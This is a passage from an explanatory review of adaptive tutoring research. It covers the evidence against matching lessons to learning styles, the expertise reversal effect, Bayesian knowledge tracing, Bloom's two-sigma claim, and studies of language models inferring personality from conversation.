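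Developers were building such systems before chatbots became common. *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (Kucharski, Braun and colleagues, 2025) covers 61 designs, from papers published between 2003 and 2023, that added adaptive teaching to the platforms where schools and universities keep their course material. Thirty-two adapted to learning style, nearly as many as the 36 that adapted to what the learner knew. Most often, the designs that used learning style adapted to nothing else.

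Convenience explains part of this popularity. A system that adapts to knowledge has to keep track of a student's answers, whereas one that adapts to learning style can use a single questionnaire. Kucharski and colleagues also found that most of the style-based designs used an established educational model, while few of the knowledge-based ones did. They counted this in favor of learning styles, although an established model can still be wrong.

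The developers' reported results don't help much either. Only 25 of the 61 designs had a reported effect on learning or teaching, and all of those effects were positive. Kucharski and colleagues suspected that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished or had never evaluated their systems. Some evaluations covered only one session.

### What a fair test requires

Pashler and his three co-authors, all psychologists who study learning or attention, set out what an experiment would have to do to support matching:

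1. Sort learners into groups by style, for example visual and auditory.
2. Within each group, assign people at random to one of at least two teaching methods. Some visual learners then get diagrams and others get narration, and the same goes for auditory learners.
3. Give everyone the same test at the end.
4. Look for a crossover, with a different method working best for each group.

Each step rules out a different mistake. If visual learners could choose their method, the keener students might all choose diagrams. If each group took a different test, their scores wouldn't be comparable. The last step checks whether diagrams are better than narration for both groups.

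Pashler and colleagues reviewed the literature with this test in mind and found "virtually no evidence" of the necessary pattern. Very few studies had used a suitable design, and several of these contradicted the hypothesis. They also warned against concluding that every version of learning styles had failed, because researchers had never tested many of them.

Reviewers with strict criteria still find little usable evidence on learning styles. The Education Endowment Foundation, a British charity that rates teaching methods for schools, updated its review in October 2025 and found no studies that met its criteria.

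### A positive average from 21 experiments

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024) applied nearly the same test in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. They looked for experiments that sorted people into at least two styles and compared matched with unmatched teaching. The method that matched one style had to be the mismatch for another. They relaxed one of Pashler's conditions by accepting two experiments without random assignment. The meta-analysis included 21 studies with 1,712 participants, mostly university students, and 101 effect sizes.

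People whose teaching matched their learning style did better on average. The pooled effect was 0.31 standard deviations in the article's summary and 0.32 in its results section, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.57. The researchers had no obvious bias toward this result. Clinton-Lisell was taught during her training that learning styles were a myth, and her co-author had stopped using style questionnaires because of the research against them.

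The effect of matching varied widely between studies. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.77, a standard deviation of about 0.88. If the true effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.32, about two-thirds of them fall between −0.56 and 1.20, so matching would greatly harm learning in some experiments and greatly help it in others. The researchers tested whether the learning style, study design, study quality or form of the test explained these differences, and none did.

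Only five studies met the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, which assesses education research for the US government. The most common failing was not reporting how reliable the tests were. The tests may still have been reliable, but the omission makes the results harder to trust. Most of the experiments also lasted only one session.

In 85% of the studies, researchers dropped participants whose scores did not clearly indicate one style. In a 2020 experiment by Rogowsky and colleagues, 34 fifth-grade pupils had a clear preference for reading or listening and 73 did not. Lehmann and Seufert, also in 2020, chose 42 students from a pool of 223. A tutor must also teach pupils whose questionnaire results are unclear, and matching would not help them even if it helped others.

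Finally, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger counted crossovers, which are outcomes where learners of at least two styles did better with matched teaching than with unmatched teaching. Of the 42 outcome measures in the experiments that allowed this comparison, 11 (26%) showed a crossover. On most of the others, learners with one style did better with matched teaching and learners with the other did worse, which means that the same method was better for both.

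### Why matching can win on average and still be the worse choice

The positive average is consistent with the scarcity of crossovers. If auditory learners gain slightly more from matching than visual learners lose, matching will help on average, but giving everyone the auditory method would still be better.

In a 2018 experiment by Rassaei, 62 adults learning English read passages containing new words. When they moved the cursor over a word, they got its definition, either as text or as a recording. Rassaei had classified 32 participants as auditory learners and 30 as visual learners, and treated text as the matched version for the visual learners. After reading, both groups took tests on the new words.

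On the first test of producing the words, learners who had heard the definitions outscored those who had read them, by 2.02 standard deviations among auditory learners and 1.48 among visual learners. A meta-analysis records these results as +2.02 for matching auditory learners and −1.48 for matching visual learners. Their average, +0.27, looks like modest support for the matching hypothesis.

Giving everyone audio produces a better average result than matching, although a developer who saw only the +0.27 would choose matching. Auditory learners get audio in both cases, so their results are the same. Visual learners get text under matching, which lowers their average result by 1.48. They make up about half of the group, so matching lowers the overall average by about 0.74.

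The figure of 0.74 is approximate because each effect size uses the standard deviation of its own comparison, which may differ between auditory and visual learners. Effects as large as 2.02 are also rare in education and would probably shrink in a bigger study. But both groups did better with audio, so these problems don't affect the direction of the result.

Cuevas and Dawson (2018) found an even larger advantage for a single method. They gave 183 students 20 statements and had some picture what each statement described and others think about how it would sound. Picturing the statements improved memory by 2.13 standard deviations for visual learners and 2.87 for auditory learners. On average, matched students did worse than mismatched ones.

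The table compares these two experiments with two others. Ge (2021) taught grammar to 140 students through online lessons with either narration or on-screen text. Kassaian (2007) had 66 students learn new words by hearing or seeing them. The last two columns are based on the assumption that both styles are equally common.

| Experiment | Better method for auditory learners | Better method for visual learners | Matching compared with mismatching | Matching compared with the best uniform method |
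|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rassaei, definitions of new words | Audio, by 2.02 | Audio, by 1.48 | +0.27 | −0.74 |
| Ge, grammar lessons | Text, by 0.74 | Text, by 1.20 | +0.23 | −0.37 |
| Cuevas and Dawson, remembering statements | Mental pictures, by 2.87 | Mental pictures, by 2.13 | −0.37 | −1.44 |
| Kassaian, new words, first week | Hearing, by 0.78 | Seeing, by 0.80 | +0.79 | +0.39 |

Matching beats mismatching in three of the four experiments, but it beats giving everyone the single best method in only one. The best method depends much more on the task than on the learner. Audio was better for everyone in Rassaei's experiment, and text was better for everyone in Ge's.

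By the same reasoning, when both styles count equally, the pooled figure estimates i, the type-specific advantage, while the gain from adapting is (i − m)/2, where m is the better method's common advantage. If i is 0.31, matching improves on the best uniform method by at most about 0.16. The gain is smaller if one method is better overall.

Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger compared the effect they found for matching, 0.31, with the effects of changes that help students regardless of style. Dividing a lesson into sections that learners go through at their own pace had an effect of about 0.32 in an earlier meta-analysis, and removing interesting but irrelevant details had an effect of about 0.33. This comparison makes matching look better than it should, because those two figures are gains for everyone over a plainer lesson, while the figure for matching is a gain over deliberately mismatched teaching.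 They concluded that the benefits of matching were too small and too infrequent to justify using it widely.

### The experiments that found crossovers

Matching did pass the test in some experiments, and defenders of learning styles can reasonably cite them as evidence. The 11 crossovers come from seven studies, of which Kassaian's is the most impressive. Each student learned some words by hearing them and others by seeing them, and students of both styles did better with their own method by 0.64 to 0.80 standard deviations in each of two weeks. If results like this held generally, a tutor that matched its teaching to style would outperform the best uniform method by more than 0.3 standard deviations, a worthwhile gain.

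Other cases are weaker. Chui and colleagues tested 18 trainee pilots, and Tadayonifar and colleagues tested 13 language students. In Chen and Sun's experiment with 139 fifth-grade pupils, the benefits of matching were only 0.11 and 0.08. Four of the 11 crossovers come from one experiment by Hazra and colleagues, which included only 15 verbal learners. Those crossovers appeared on all four measures for a history lesson, but there were none for an engineering lesson.

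Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger counted a crossover whenever the benefits for both styles were above zero, however small. If two methods were equally good and style made no difference, chance would produce two positive results about a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the proportion they found. But chance should produce two negative results just as often, and their table contains only three such cases, so some of the crossovers may be real.

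Even a real crossover may reflect students' skills rather than their learning styles. Kam and colleagues tested how much 60 students of English relied on captions, then showed them a video lecture with or without captions. Students who relied on captions more did better with them, and the others did better without. But students who rely on captions may find spoken English hard to follow, and could stop needing them after a few months of practice. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger suggest that in other studies, too, people who say they prefer reading may just be better at it.

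Students' expectations could also produce a crossover. In most of the experiments, people answered questions about their style shortly before the lesson, so they could tell whether the lesson matched it. Moser and Zumbach (2015) gave students a style questionnaire and then falsely told them that they were visualizers or verbalizers. Students learned more from material that fitted the false label, but matching material to their real scores made no difference. If this explains the other crossovers, a tutor could get the same benefit by telling every student that the best uniform method suits their style, although it would have to deceive them.

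Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger found nothing that the seven studies had in common. The studies differed in the learners' ages, the questionnaires and the subject matter, so even if all of the crossovers are real, there is no rule for predicting when another will appear.

### Why other reviews report larger or smaller effects

*Learning Styles, Preferences, or Strategies?* (2025), an article by John Hattie and Timothy O'Leary in *Educational Psychology Review*, draws on 17 earlier meta-analyses and reports a much lower average effect of 0.04 in studies that tested matching. It separates these from studies that correlated style scores with achievement, where the average correlation was 0.24.

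The gap between 0.04 and 0.31 probably comes from the choice of studies. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger included only experiments on how information is presented, such as in text or speech, and only those that tested each method on learners of both styles. Other meta-analyses have covered other ways of classifying learners. One by Peterson and Meissel, which ACU describes as the strongest evidence on the subject, pooled 15 studies that classified people as verbal or imagery learners and as wholistic or analytic learners, and found average effects close to zero. The results also vary so much that adding or removing a few studies can change the average considerably. Either way, the potential gain is small. If the two styles are equally common, an effect of 0.04 means matching could improve on the best uniform method by at most 0.02.

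The correlation of 0.24 is larger, but it has no bearing on matching. Suppose students who say they like to break problems into parts get better grades than students who don't. This may be because breaking problems into parts is a good way to study. In that case the others should learn to do it too, and there is no reason to give the two groups different lessons. Hattie and O'Leary found that correlational studies often confuse styles with strategies in this way. This is another case of Cronbach's useless predictor, which a teacher can use to predict who will do well but not to decide what to do differently.

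Evidence for Learning's *Learning styles*, an Australian review for schools, reports that Hattie had already combined eight meta-analyses of learning styles in 2009 and found an average effect of 0.41. He attributed the positive results to the same confusion. Hattie told EducationHQ, a news site for teachers, that research on learning styles had since shifted from testing the matching hypothesis to looking for correlations.

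This shift helps explain why reviews can seem to contradict each other. *Learning Styles* (McGill, 2025) contrasts Hattie and O'Leary's conclusion with that of another recent meta-analysis, which found that learning styles do work. To judge between them, a reader needs to know whether the studies compared matched with unmatched teaching. If they only correlated style with grades, or compared a style-based course with ordinary lessons, a positive result provides little evidence that matching works.

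### What defenders say in reply

Nawarathne and colleagues respond to the criticism mainly by arguing that generative AI makes rigid matching unnecessary, because a model can offer the same content in several formats at once and let students choose what works for them. They also warn against treating styles as fixed traits.

This is a reasonable way to build a tutor, but it gives up most of the matching hypothesis. A tutor that offers everyone text, diagrams and audio teaches all students the same way and does not need to know their styles. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger recommend something similar, because there is good evidence that combining words with relevant pictures helps students in general. Letting students choose a single format, however, helps only if they choose well. Nawarathne and colleagues return to matching elsewhere in their review, where they suggest sorting students by preferred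 learning mode as well as by level, and giving feedback in the form that each student prefers.

AI weakens one common objection to matching, that preparing several versions of every lesson takes too much time and money. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger advised against matching partly for this reason. A language model can turn a text into a script or a list of steps in seconds. But matching still does harm when one format is better for everyone. In Rassaei's experiment, the visual learners were worse off with text definitions, and producing those definitions for free would not have changed that.

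Many teachers also believe in learning styles because they have seen them work. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, describes helping someone who said he preferred to work hands-on. Downes had the man share his screen and gave him pointers as he completed the task, and it was "like he could suddenly see." Downes asks how to reconcile an experience like this with researchers' scepticism.

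The man probably did learn better that way. But the story doesn't include a learner who claims to prefer reading, so we can't tell whether practice with immediate pointers would have helped that person just as much. *Why learning styles are hard to give up* gives a similar example from the learner's side. Its author can understand why a tilted gyroscope turns instead of falling only by watching a demonstration, while Einstein could have learned it from a dull text. A good demonstration would still have been the better method for both, so the author's need for one reflects a difference in ability rather than a visual learning style.

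Downes now seems to hold a similar view. Commenting on Hattie and O'Leary's article, he agrees that there is no evidence for adapting teaching to learning styles and says that the whole debate confuses teaching strategies with learning strategies (Downes, 2025).

Another reply is that people's minds differ, but it doesn't follow that each kind of mind needs its own kind of lesson. Pashler and colleagues accept that people differ in their preferences and in some fairly specific abilities. *Einstein's Beams and Feynman's Colors* (2025) opens with a more unusual difference, the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that he saw the letters in equations in color and wondered what they looked like to his students. Without a test, there would be no reason to expect Feynman to have learned more physics from textbooks printed in his colors.

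The most serious defense of the matching hypothesis is that researchers had not tested many versions of it, a point Pashler and colleagues made even as they criticized the theory. This still seems to be true. All but one of the experiments that Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger pooled dealt only with some combination of pictures, text and sound. The other included kinesthetic learners, whom instructors taught to insert a needle into a vein. The results therefore provide very little evidence about whether active and reflective learners, or sequential and global ones, need different lessons. A developer who uses the full Felder-Silverman model is relying mostly on untested claims, and on a visual-verbal scale for which the evidence is poor.

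### What a label does to a learner

A style label can also affect how other people see a pupil. EducationHQ describes a 2023 study in which parents, teachers and children judged pupils labelled as visual or hands-on learners. All three groups thought the visual learners were more intelligent. Parents and teachers also expected visual learners to get better grades in most of the main school subjects, including mathematics and languages, and hands-on learners to do better in sport, music and art. The judges knew little about the pupils beyond their supposed style, so the label itself must have caused much of the difference in their judgments.

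Teachers' labels may also be inaccurate. Scientific American's *Enough with the learning styles already* reports that teachers' judgments of their students' styles were unrelated to the students' own preferences or to their intellectual ability. A child mistaken for a hands-on learner could face lower expectations in mathematics for no reason.

Labels may also affect learners. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger worry that people who believe they can learn only from pictures will avoid reading and so never get better at it. Moser and Zumbach's false labels show that learners' beliefs about their style can change how much they learn from a lesson, at least for a short time. Evidence for Learning adds that Australian research has found learning-style labels especially problematic for Indigenous students. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger advise against ever attributing a learning style to a cultural group.

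So far, the evidence that style labels change expectations is stronger than the evidence that they lower achievement. The 2023 study measured opinions of hypothetical pupils rather than outcomes for real ones. It is plausible that labels also lead people to neglect their weaker skills, but this is mostly untested. Still, developers can avoid much of the risk by keeping style labels out of the profiles that students and teachers see. A teacher who reads "hands-on learner" on a tutor's dashboard may expect less of that pupil in mathematics, even if the tutor teaches every pupil the same way.

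## Adapting to what a learner knows

A tutor can also adapt to how much of the topic a student has learned instead of to what kind of person the student is. On this view, beginners need more help than advanced students, and each student needs less help as they learn. Methods that are better for beginners can become worse for people who know more, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. The evidence for this effect is much stronger than the evidence that the best teaching method depends on personality or learning style.

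### Why help can become a hindrance

*Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) explains the effect through working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. Long-term memory has no such limit and can store many details as one familiar unit. Someone who has solved dozens of linear equations recognizes 5 − 2x = 11 as a single kind of problem, while a beginner has to keep track of the 5, the minus sign, the 2 and the rules for moving terms across the equals sign. The equation therefore puts a heavier cognitive load (demand on working memory) on the beginner.

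A worked example is a problem with every step of the solution written out. Without one, a beginner tends to try things until something works, and this search leaves little working memory for noticing why the solution works. A student who can already solve the problem doesn't need the example, and checking its steps against the ones they know takes attention they could have used on something new.

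In a 2004 experiment, Kalyuga and John Sweller taught high-school students to calculate distances and projections in coordinate geometry. They first gave the students a quick test and split them at the median into a less and a more knowledgeable half, with 21 students in each. Within each half, some students studied worked examples and others practiced solving problems. On the final test, less knowledgeable students scored 1.20 standard deviations higher with worked examples than with problem solving, while more knowledgeable students scored 0.36 lower. With so few students, the 0.36 could easily be chance, but the difference between the two halves in the effect of worked examples was statistically significant.

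Other experiments followed the same people as they learned. In 1998, Kalyuga, Paul Chandler and Sweller taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams. At first, trainees learned more from diagrams with built-in written explanations than from diagrams alone, by 1.67 standard deviations on one of the tests. After further intensive training, the plain diagrams worked better, by 0.44 standard deviations on the same kind of test. A fixed trait can't explain this reversal, because the trainees were the same people throughout.

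By the end, the trainees rated the plain diagrams as easier to process, which supports the cognitive load explanation, but other factors may also matter. A 1996 study by McNamara and colleagues found that knowledgeable readers got more from a science text with fewer explanations, and the researchers thought this was because the sparse text made them think harder. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* adds a motivational explanation: close guidance can make capable students feel less in control. Whichever explanation is right, a tutor should withdraw help as students improve.

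### How large the reversal is

Learning and the Brain also describes a 2025 meta-analysis of the effect, in which Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with high support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot did better with low support, by 0.428.

Ceiling effects are unlikely to explain this crossover. If advanced learners all scored near the maximum, the difference between the two methods would shrink toward zero, but the learners with less support would not score higher.

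The two averages also give a rough estimate of the gain from adapting. If half of the learners are beginners, half are advanced, and the tutor can always tell which is which, high support has a common advantage, m, of about 0.04 and a type-specific advantage, i, of about 0.47. Matching support to each learner would then beat giving everyone high support by (i − m)/2, or about 0.21 standard deviations, with all of the gain going to the advanced learners. The most favorable meta-analysis of learning styles implied a gain of at most 0.16.

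The real gain may be smaller than reported, because most of the experiments in Kalyuga's review had fewer than 50 learners at each level of knowledge, and small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The reversal was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered primary schools.

Kalyuga also found that partial reversals were more common than full ones. In a partial reversal, only one group does clearly better with one method than with the other. For example, beginners may need worked examples while advanced students do equally well with or without them. Giving everyone the examples would not lower test scores, but advanced students would waste time reading them.

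### Where a beginner stops being a beginner

No one has established how much a student must know before support starts to do harm. Prior knowledge and support both vary by degrees, and researchers have used different cutoffs for each. A median split depends on who is in the sample, so a student in the upper half of one class could be in the lower half of another. In some of the studies that Kalyuga reviewed, researchers inferred prior knowledge from years of schooling instead of testing it.

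The cut-off also depends on the material. In a chemistry simulation for middle-school students, Lee and colleagues added pictures to the numbers describing a gas, such as a burner for temperature. The pictures helped students with little science knowledge and hindered the others when the lesson dealt with two quantities at a time, but they helped both groups when it dealt with three. A student who needs no support on simple problems may need it on harder ones.

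Some students know too little to use the help they are given. In a study by Seufert, guidance on how the text and pictures fitted together most helped students with a middling level of knowledge. Students with the least knowledge could not benefit from it because they lacked the subject's basic concepts. Giving these students more of the same hints would be a mistake, because they need to learn those concepts first.

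*Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021) calls for more experiments on such thresholds. The meta-analysis of 8,776 effect sizes found that prior knowledge strongly predicts how much people know after a lesson, with a correlation of 0.53. On average, though, it barely predicted how much they gained. Its correlation with normalized gains, the share of the possible improvement that a learner achieves, averaged −0.06 and varied widely between studies.

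That near-zero correlation isn't evidence against adapting to prior knowledge, which may be the reverse of Cronbach's useless predictor. If beginners gain more from worked examples and advanced students gain more from solving problems, prior knowledge may have no overall relation to gains, even though a tutor needs to know it to choose between them.

If the benefit of support falls gradually as knowledge increases, a tutor does not need to know the exact cut-off. The two methods are about equally good for students near it, so choosing the wrong one makes little difference to their learning. A tutor can also withdraw help in stages. In faded worked examples, the first example shows every step, the next leaves the last step to the student, and so on until the student solves the whole problem.

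The best pace for removing steps from examples also depends on what the learner knows. In a 2005 experiment with engineering students learning to analyze circuits, Reisslein removed one step either with every example or with every second example. Students with little prior knowledge did better with the slower pace, by 1.30 standard deviations, while the other students did better with the faster one, by 0.47.

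### Estimating what a student knows

To adapt in this way, a tutor needs a running estimate of what the student can do. A classic method is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. It treats each skill as something a student has either mastered or not, and updates the probability of mastery after every answer. It uses four numbers:

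- The starting probability that the student has mastered the skill, for example 0.40.
- The slip rate, which is the chance that a student who has mastered the skill gets a problem wrong anyway, for example 0.10.
- The guess rate, which is the chance that a student who has not mastered it gets a problem right anyway, for example 0.20.
- The learning rate, which is the chance that a student who has not mastered the skill does so while working on the problem, for example 0.15.

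Suppose 100 students each have a 0.40 probability of having mastered solving equations with a negative coefficient, such as 5 − 2x = 11. About 40 have mastered the skill, and 36 of these get the equation right while 4 slip and get it wrong. Of the other 60, 12 get it right by luck and 48 get it wrong.

There are therefore 48 correct answers, 36 of them from students who have mastered the skill. After a correct answer, the probability of mastery is 36/48, or 0.75. The tutor then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the problem:

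0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 ≈ 0.79

There are 52 wrong answers, and only 4 come from students who have mastered the skill. After a wrong answer, the probability is 4/52, or about 0.08, and the same allowance for learning raises it:

0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15 ≈ 0.22

The method only produces the estimate, so a designer has to decide how the tutor uses it. Research on expertise reversal suggests rules like those in the table. The threshold of 0.95 for moving on is common, but designers can set it higher or lower.

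| Answers so far | Estimated probability of mastery | What the tutor does next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | Sets an equation to solve |
| Wrong | 0.22 | Shows a worked example that draws attention to the minus sign, then sets a similar equation |
| Right | 0.79 | Sets another equation without any worked steps |
| Right, then wrong | 0.42 | Gives a partly worked example and leaves the last steps to the student |
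| Right, then right | 0.95 | Moves on to the next skill |

A student whose first answer is wrong would need three correct answers in a row to pass 0.95, so a careless mistake adds only a little practice.

The estimates are only as accurate as the four numbers used to calculate them. If the question had two possible answers, the guess rate would be 0.50, and one correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.40 to only 0.61. The standard version also assumes that students never forget a skill and that the designer has correctly identified which skill each problem requires. A student who copies the answer from a friend or a chatbot will appear to have mastered the skill.

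How a student solves a problem can also reveal what they know. Kalyuga and Sweller showed students a problem briefly and asked for the first step they would take. Given 5 − 2x = 11, a beginner might write −2x = 11 − 5, while an experienced student might go straight to x = −3. Scores on these tests had correlations of up to 0.92 with scores on conventional tests, and the tests took as little as a fifth of the time.

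### Bloom's two sigmas

Many developers of adaptive tutors hoped to match the gain that Benjamin Bloom claimed for one-to-one tutoring. He put it at two standard deviations, or two sigmas, which would lift an average student to the 98th percentile. In 2001, Corbett wrote that computer tutors were solving Bloom's problem of how to achieve this gain without a human tutor for every child. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, called his 2023 talk about its AI tutor "The Two Sigma Solution."

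*The 2 Sigma Problem* (Bloom, 1984) relied on the doctoral dissertations of Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned pupils in grades 4, 5 and 8 to ordinary classes, "mastery learning" classes or tutoring, and taught them probability or cartography for three weeks. The mastery learning classes were as large as the ordinary ones, but their pupils also took tests that showed what they had missed, and then got help with it.

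Paul von Hippel read both dissertations for Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* and concluded that the experiments were well designed. He found that the tutored pupils did score two standard deviations higher, but not because of tutoring alone. A tutored pupil who scored below 80% on a quiz in Anania's study, or below 90% in Burke's, got corrections and then took a new quiz. Pupils in ordinary classes didn't get this second chance. According to Burke, the feedback and retesting gave tutored pupils about an hour more instruction per week. The tutors also had special training.

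Mastery learning pupils, who had feedback and retesting but no tutor, outscored ordinary classes by about 1.1 standard deviations. This leaves about 0.9 of the two-standard-deviation gain for tutoring itself. That figure also depends on the narrow tests, which covered only three weeks of unfamiliar material. A 1982 meta-analysis of tutoring found an average effect of 0.84 on tests that researchers wrote for their own studies, but only 0.27 on broader standardized tests. The average across all 65 studies was 0.33. A 2020 meta-analysis of 96 randomized studies found an average effect of 0.37, and none of those studies found an effect of two standard deviations.

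Bloom's claim still provides some support for adapting to what a learner knows. About half of the result seems to come from correcting what a pupil got wrong and testing again before moving on, which is a simple form of this adaptation. But we can't tell from the experiments how much of that half came from fitting the corrections to each pupil rather than from the extra practice and time.

### Tutoring systems before language models

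The computer tutors that Bloom's claim inspired usually count as intelligent tutoring systems if they keep a detailed model of what a student knows and adapt to it. Such a system typically has an outer loop that chooses each problem and an inner loop that guides the student through its steps. If a student turns 5 − 2x = 11 into 2x = 6, the inner loop points out the missing minus sign at once.

*Promising Research Results On Specific Forms Of Adaptive Learning / ITS* (Hill, 2015) summarizes a 2014 meta-analysis by Ma and colleagues, the largest review of intelligent tutoring systems from the period. It covered 107 studies with 14,321 participants. Students learned more with an intelligent tutoring system than in large classes with a teacher (by 0.42 standard deviations), with textbooks or workbooks (0.35), or with other educational software (0.57). They did about as well as students with a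 human tutor.

These figures show that well-built tutoring software was useful long before chatbots, but not how much of the benefit came from adapting. The comparison with other software comes closest to isolating that effect, but intelligent tutoring systems also differed from simpler programs in their step-by-step hints and quick, specific feedback. A system could give every student the same hint for the same mistake without estimating what anyone knew.

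*How effective is adapted learning software in classroom?*, a summary by the Technical University of Munich, gives the overall advantage of adaptive software as 0.34. But the control groups used anything from non-adaptive software to worksheets, so this figure combines the effect of adapting with the effects of having a different lesson. Gerard, Matuk and colleagues recognized this problem in *Automated, adaptive guidance for K–12 education*, and their meta-analysis separated 24 comparisons with typical teaching from 29 that isolated particular features of the guidance.

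In *A meta‐analysis of moderators of the effects of technology‐enhanced adaptive learning*, Wang, Tigelaar and colleagues (2025) studied what makes these effects larger or smaller among primary and secondary pupils. Major et al. pooled studies from low- and middle-income countries and found that personalized learning technology had an average benefit of 0.18. The effect of programs that adapted to the learner's level was 0.35, significantly larger than that of programs that only linked lessons to learners' interests or personalized their feedback, support or tests.

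This comparison is some of the most direct evidence that adapting to what learners know helps more than adapting to what they like. However, it compares different programs from different studies, and programs that track a learner's level may also be better in other ways.

In research on military training, a 2024 meta-analysis of 30 publications also compared types of adaptation. It found the largest benefits when training adjusted task difficulty. The next largest came from adjusting the amount of support and from letting trainees skip what they already knew or go back over what they didn't. All of these adaptations respond to what a trainee can currently do.

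### Separating adaptation from everything else

Kalyuga and Sweller tried to isolate the effect of adaptation in two studies of algebra tutorials. The adaptive version used quick tests to decide how many worked steps each student saw and when to move on. Some students in the control groups were "yoked" to a partner in the adaptive group. They worked through the stages chosen for that partner, so they got similar material that wasn't selected based on their own knowledge. The adaptive groups gained more, by 0.46 standard deviations in the first study and 0.55 in the second.

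The results are good and the design is strong, but the comparison is weaker because students in the control groups had to work through the whole set of tasks. The researchers were also testing their own method on a narrow topic.

A larger trial in ordinary schools was less encouraging. Van Klaveren and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of adaptive versus static practicing on student learning*, randomly assigned students in Dutch secondary schools to adaptive practice software or a version with fixed exercises. On average, the adaptive version made no difference to test scores, and higher-ability students scored slightly higher, by 0.08, with the fixed version. Students with the adaptive version got harder exercises, practiced longer and answered fewer questions correctly.

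The software in this trial adapted the difficulty of exercises, not the amount of support, so the result doesn't refute the expertise reversal effect. Many students also used the software very little. But the trial shows that a program can respond to students' answers and still choose exercises that are no better for them than a fixed set. The Taipei trial, which also tested adaptive problem selection on its own, did find a small benefit.

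*Adapting training in real time*, an experiment in military psychology, shows how average difficulty can confound tests of adaptive training. It compared constant difficulty with two adaptive schedules. One adjusted difficulty during each training scenario, and people who started out performing poorly benefited most from it. The other adjusted difficulty only between scenarios. Its gains seemed to come from the average difficulty of the tasks, so a fixed program at the right level might have done just as well.

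Results for adaptive support are also mixed. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes a randomized trial comparing two versions of a learning game, one that adjusted its support to the player and one that did not. Test scores did not differ between the two groups, either soon afterwards or later. With 31 people in each group, though, the trial would probably have missed anything but a large effect.

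Even when adaptation helps, the computer may not need to make every decision. In a 2006 study of air traffic control training, Salden and colleagues found that personalized task selection beat a fixed sequence by 0.58 standard deviations, but it made no difference whether the system or the learner chose the tasks. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability?*, a meta-analysis of 217 studies of simulations in higher education, found that computers were better at deciding how much support to give, while learners seemed better at deciding when to move on. Beginners may be an exception. Kalyuga notes that giving learners control has more often reduced learning than improved it, and argues that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can choose their own tasks well.

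## Can a tutor infer a trait and act on it?

Even if the best way to teach depended on a student's personality, a tutor would still have to infer that personality and adapt its teaching to it. Language models can infer something about personality from what people write, but an ordinary tutoring conversation contains very little evidence of it. When given a student profile, the models do change their teaching plans, though sometimes in response to details that have nothing to do with learning.

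### Where a tutor gets its profile

The most direct way to learn about a learner's traits is a questionnaire. Most personality research uses the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and moodiness). The standard questionnaires have about 44 to 60 items. Ten-item versions are quicker but less precise. Borchers, Deininger and Pardos (2026) warn in *Toward Trait-Aware Learning Analytics* that people may distort their answers if something depends on the result.

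A tutor that stores past conversations can infer traits from them instead. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a system that did this with the ChatGPT histories of people who had agreed to it. The system looked for recurring themes in up to 100 recent conversations per person, using up to four of the person's messages from each. From these themes it inferred personality, values and cognitive style, as well as health, routines and relationships. A student who once asked a chatbot about a medical problem might not expect an algebra tutor to know about it.

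If the tutor has no history of the student, it has only what the student writes in the current lesson and a log of their actions, such as when they start work or how often they correct an answer. Borchers and colleagues mention a study in which such behavior correlated moderately with conscientiousness.

However, behavior can have many causes. A student who always registers late for courses may be procrastinating, or may be waiting for an employer to set next month's shifts. In another study that Borchers and colleagues cite, students' logged behavior often didn't match the learning goals they reported. Some students "game the system" by exploiting a program's hints to get answers without learning, and research has found strong evidence that this behavior depends on the lesson. A tutor could therefore mistake the effect of a badly designed lesson for laziness.

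### How well models infer personality from text

Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, tested this with 566 American adults. Each person exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4 and then filled in a personality questionnaire. GPT-4 estimated their scores from the transcript. How well the estimates matched the questionnaire depended on the chatbot's instructions:

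- When it had to assess the person's personality without letting them know, the average correlation across the five traits was 0.44.
- When it had to get to know the person, the correlation was 0.22.
- When it had to be a helpful assistant, the correlation was 0.12.

An algebra tutor is most like the assistant, because it mainly responds to questions about the subject. The tutor could also ask personal questions, and people found the covert assessment just as pleasant as the getting-to-know-you chat. But those questions would take time away from algebra, and many students would object if they knew why the tutor was asking.

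Guided conversations can do somewhat better. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had 33 people hold 20 short chats with a model, each built around a question such as how they had handled a recent mistake. Correlations between the model's trait scores and those from a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. Participants thought the two methods were equally accurate, even though the results often differed. Asking students whether a profile sounds right is therefore a weak check of its accuracy.

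Results from other kinds of text are worse. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models transcripts of interviews in which adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Such interviews are much more revealing than a typical algebra lesson, but the models' ratings did not correlate above 0.25 with people's own questionnaire scores on any trait. The questionnaire had only ten items, which probably lowered the correlations.

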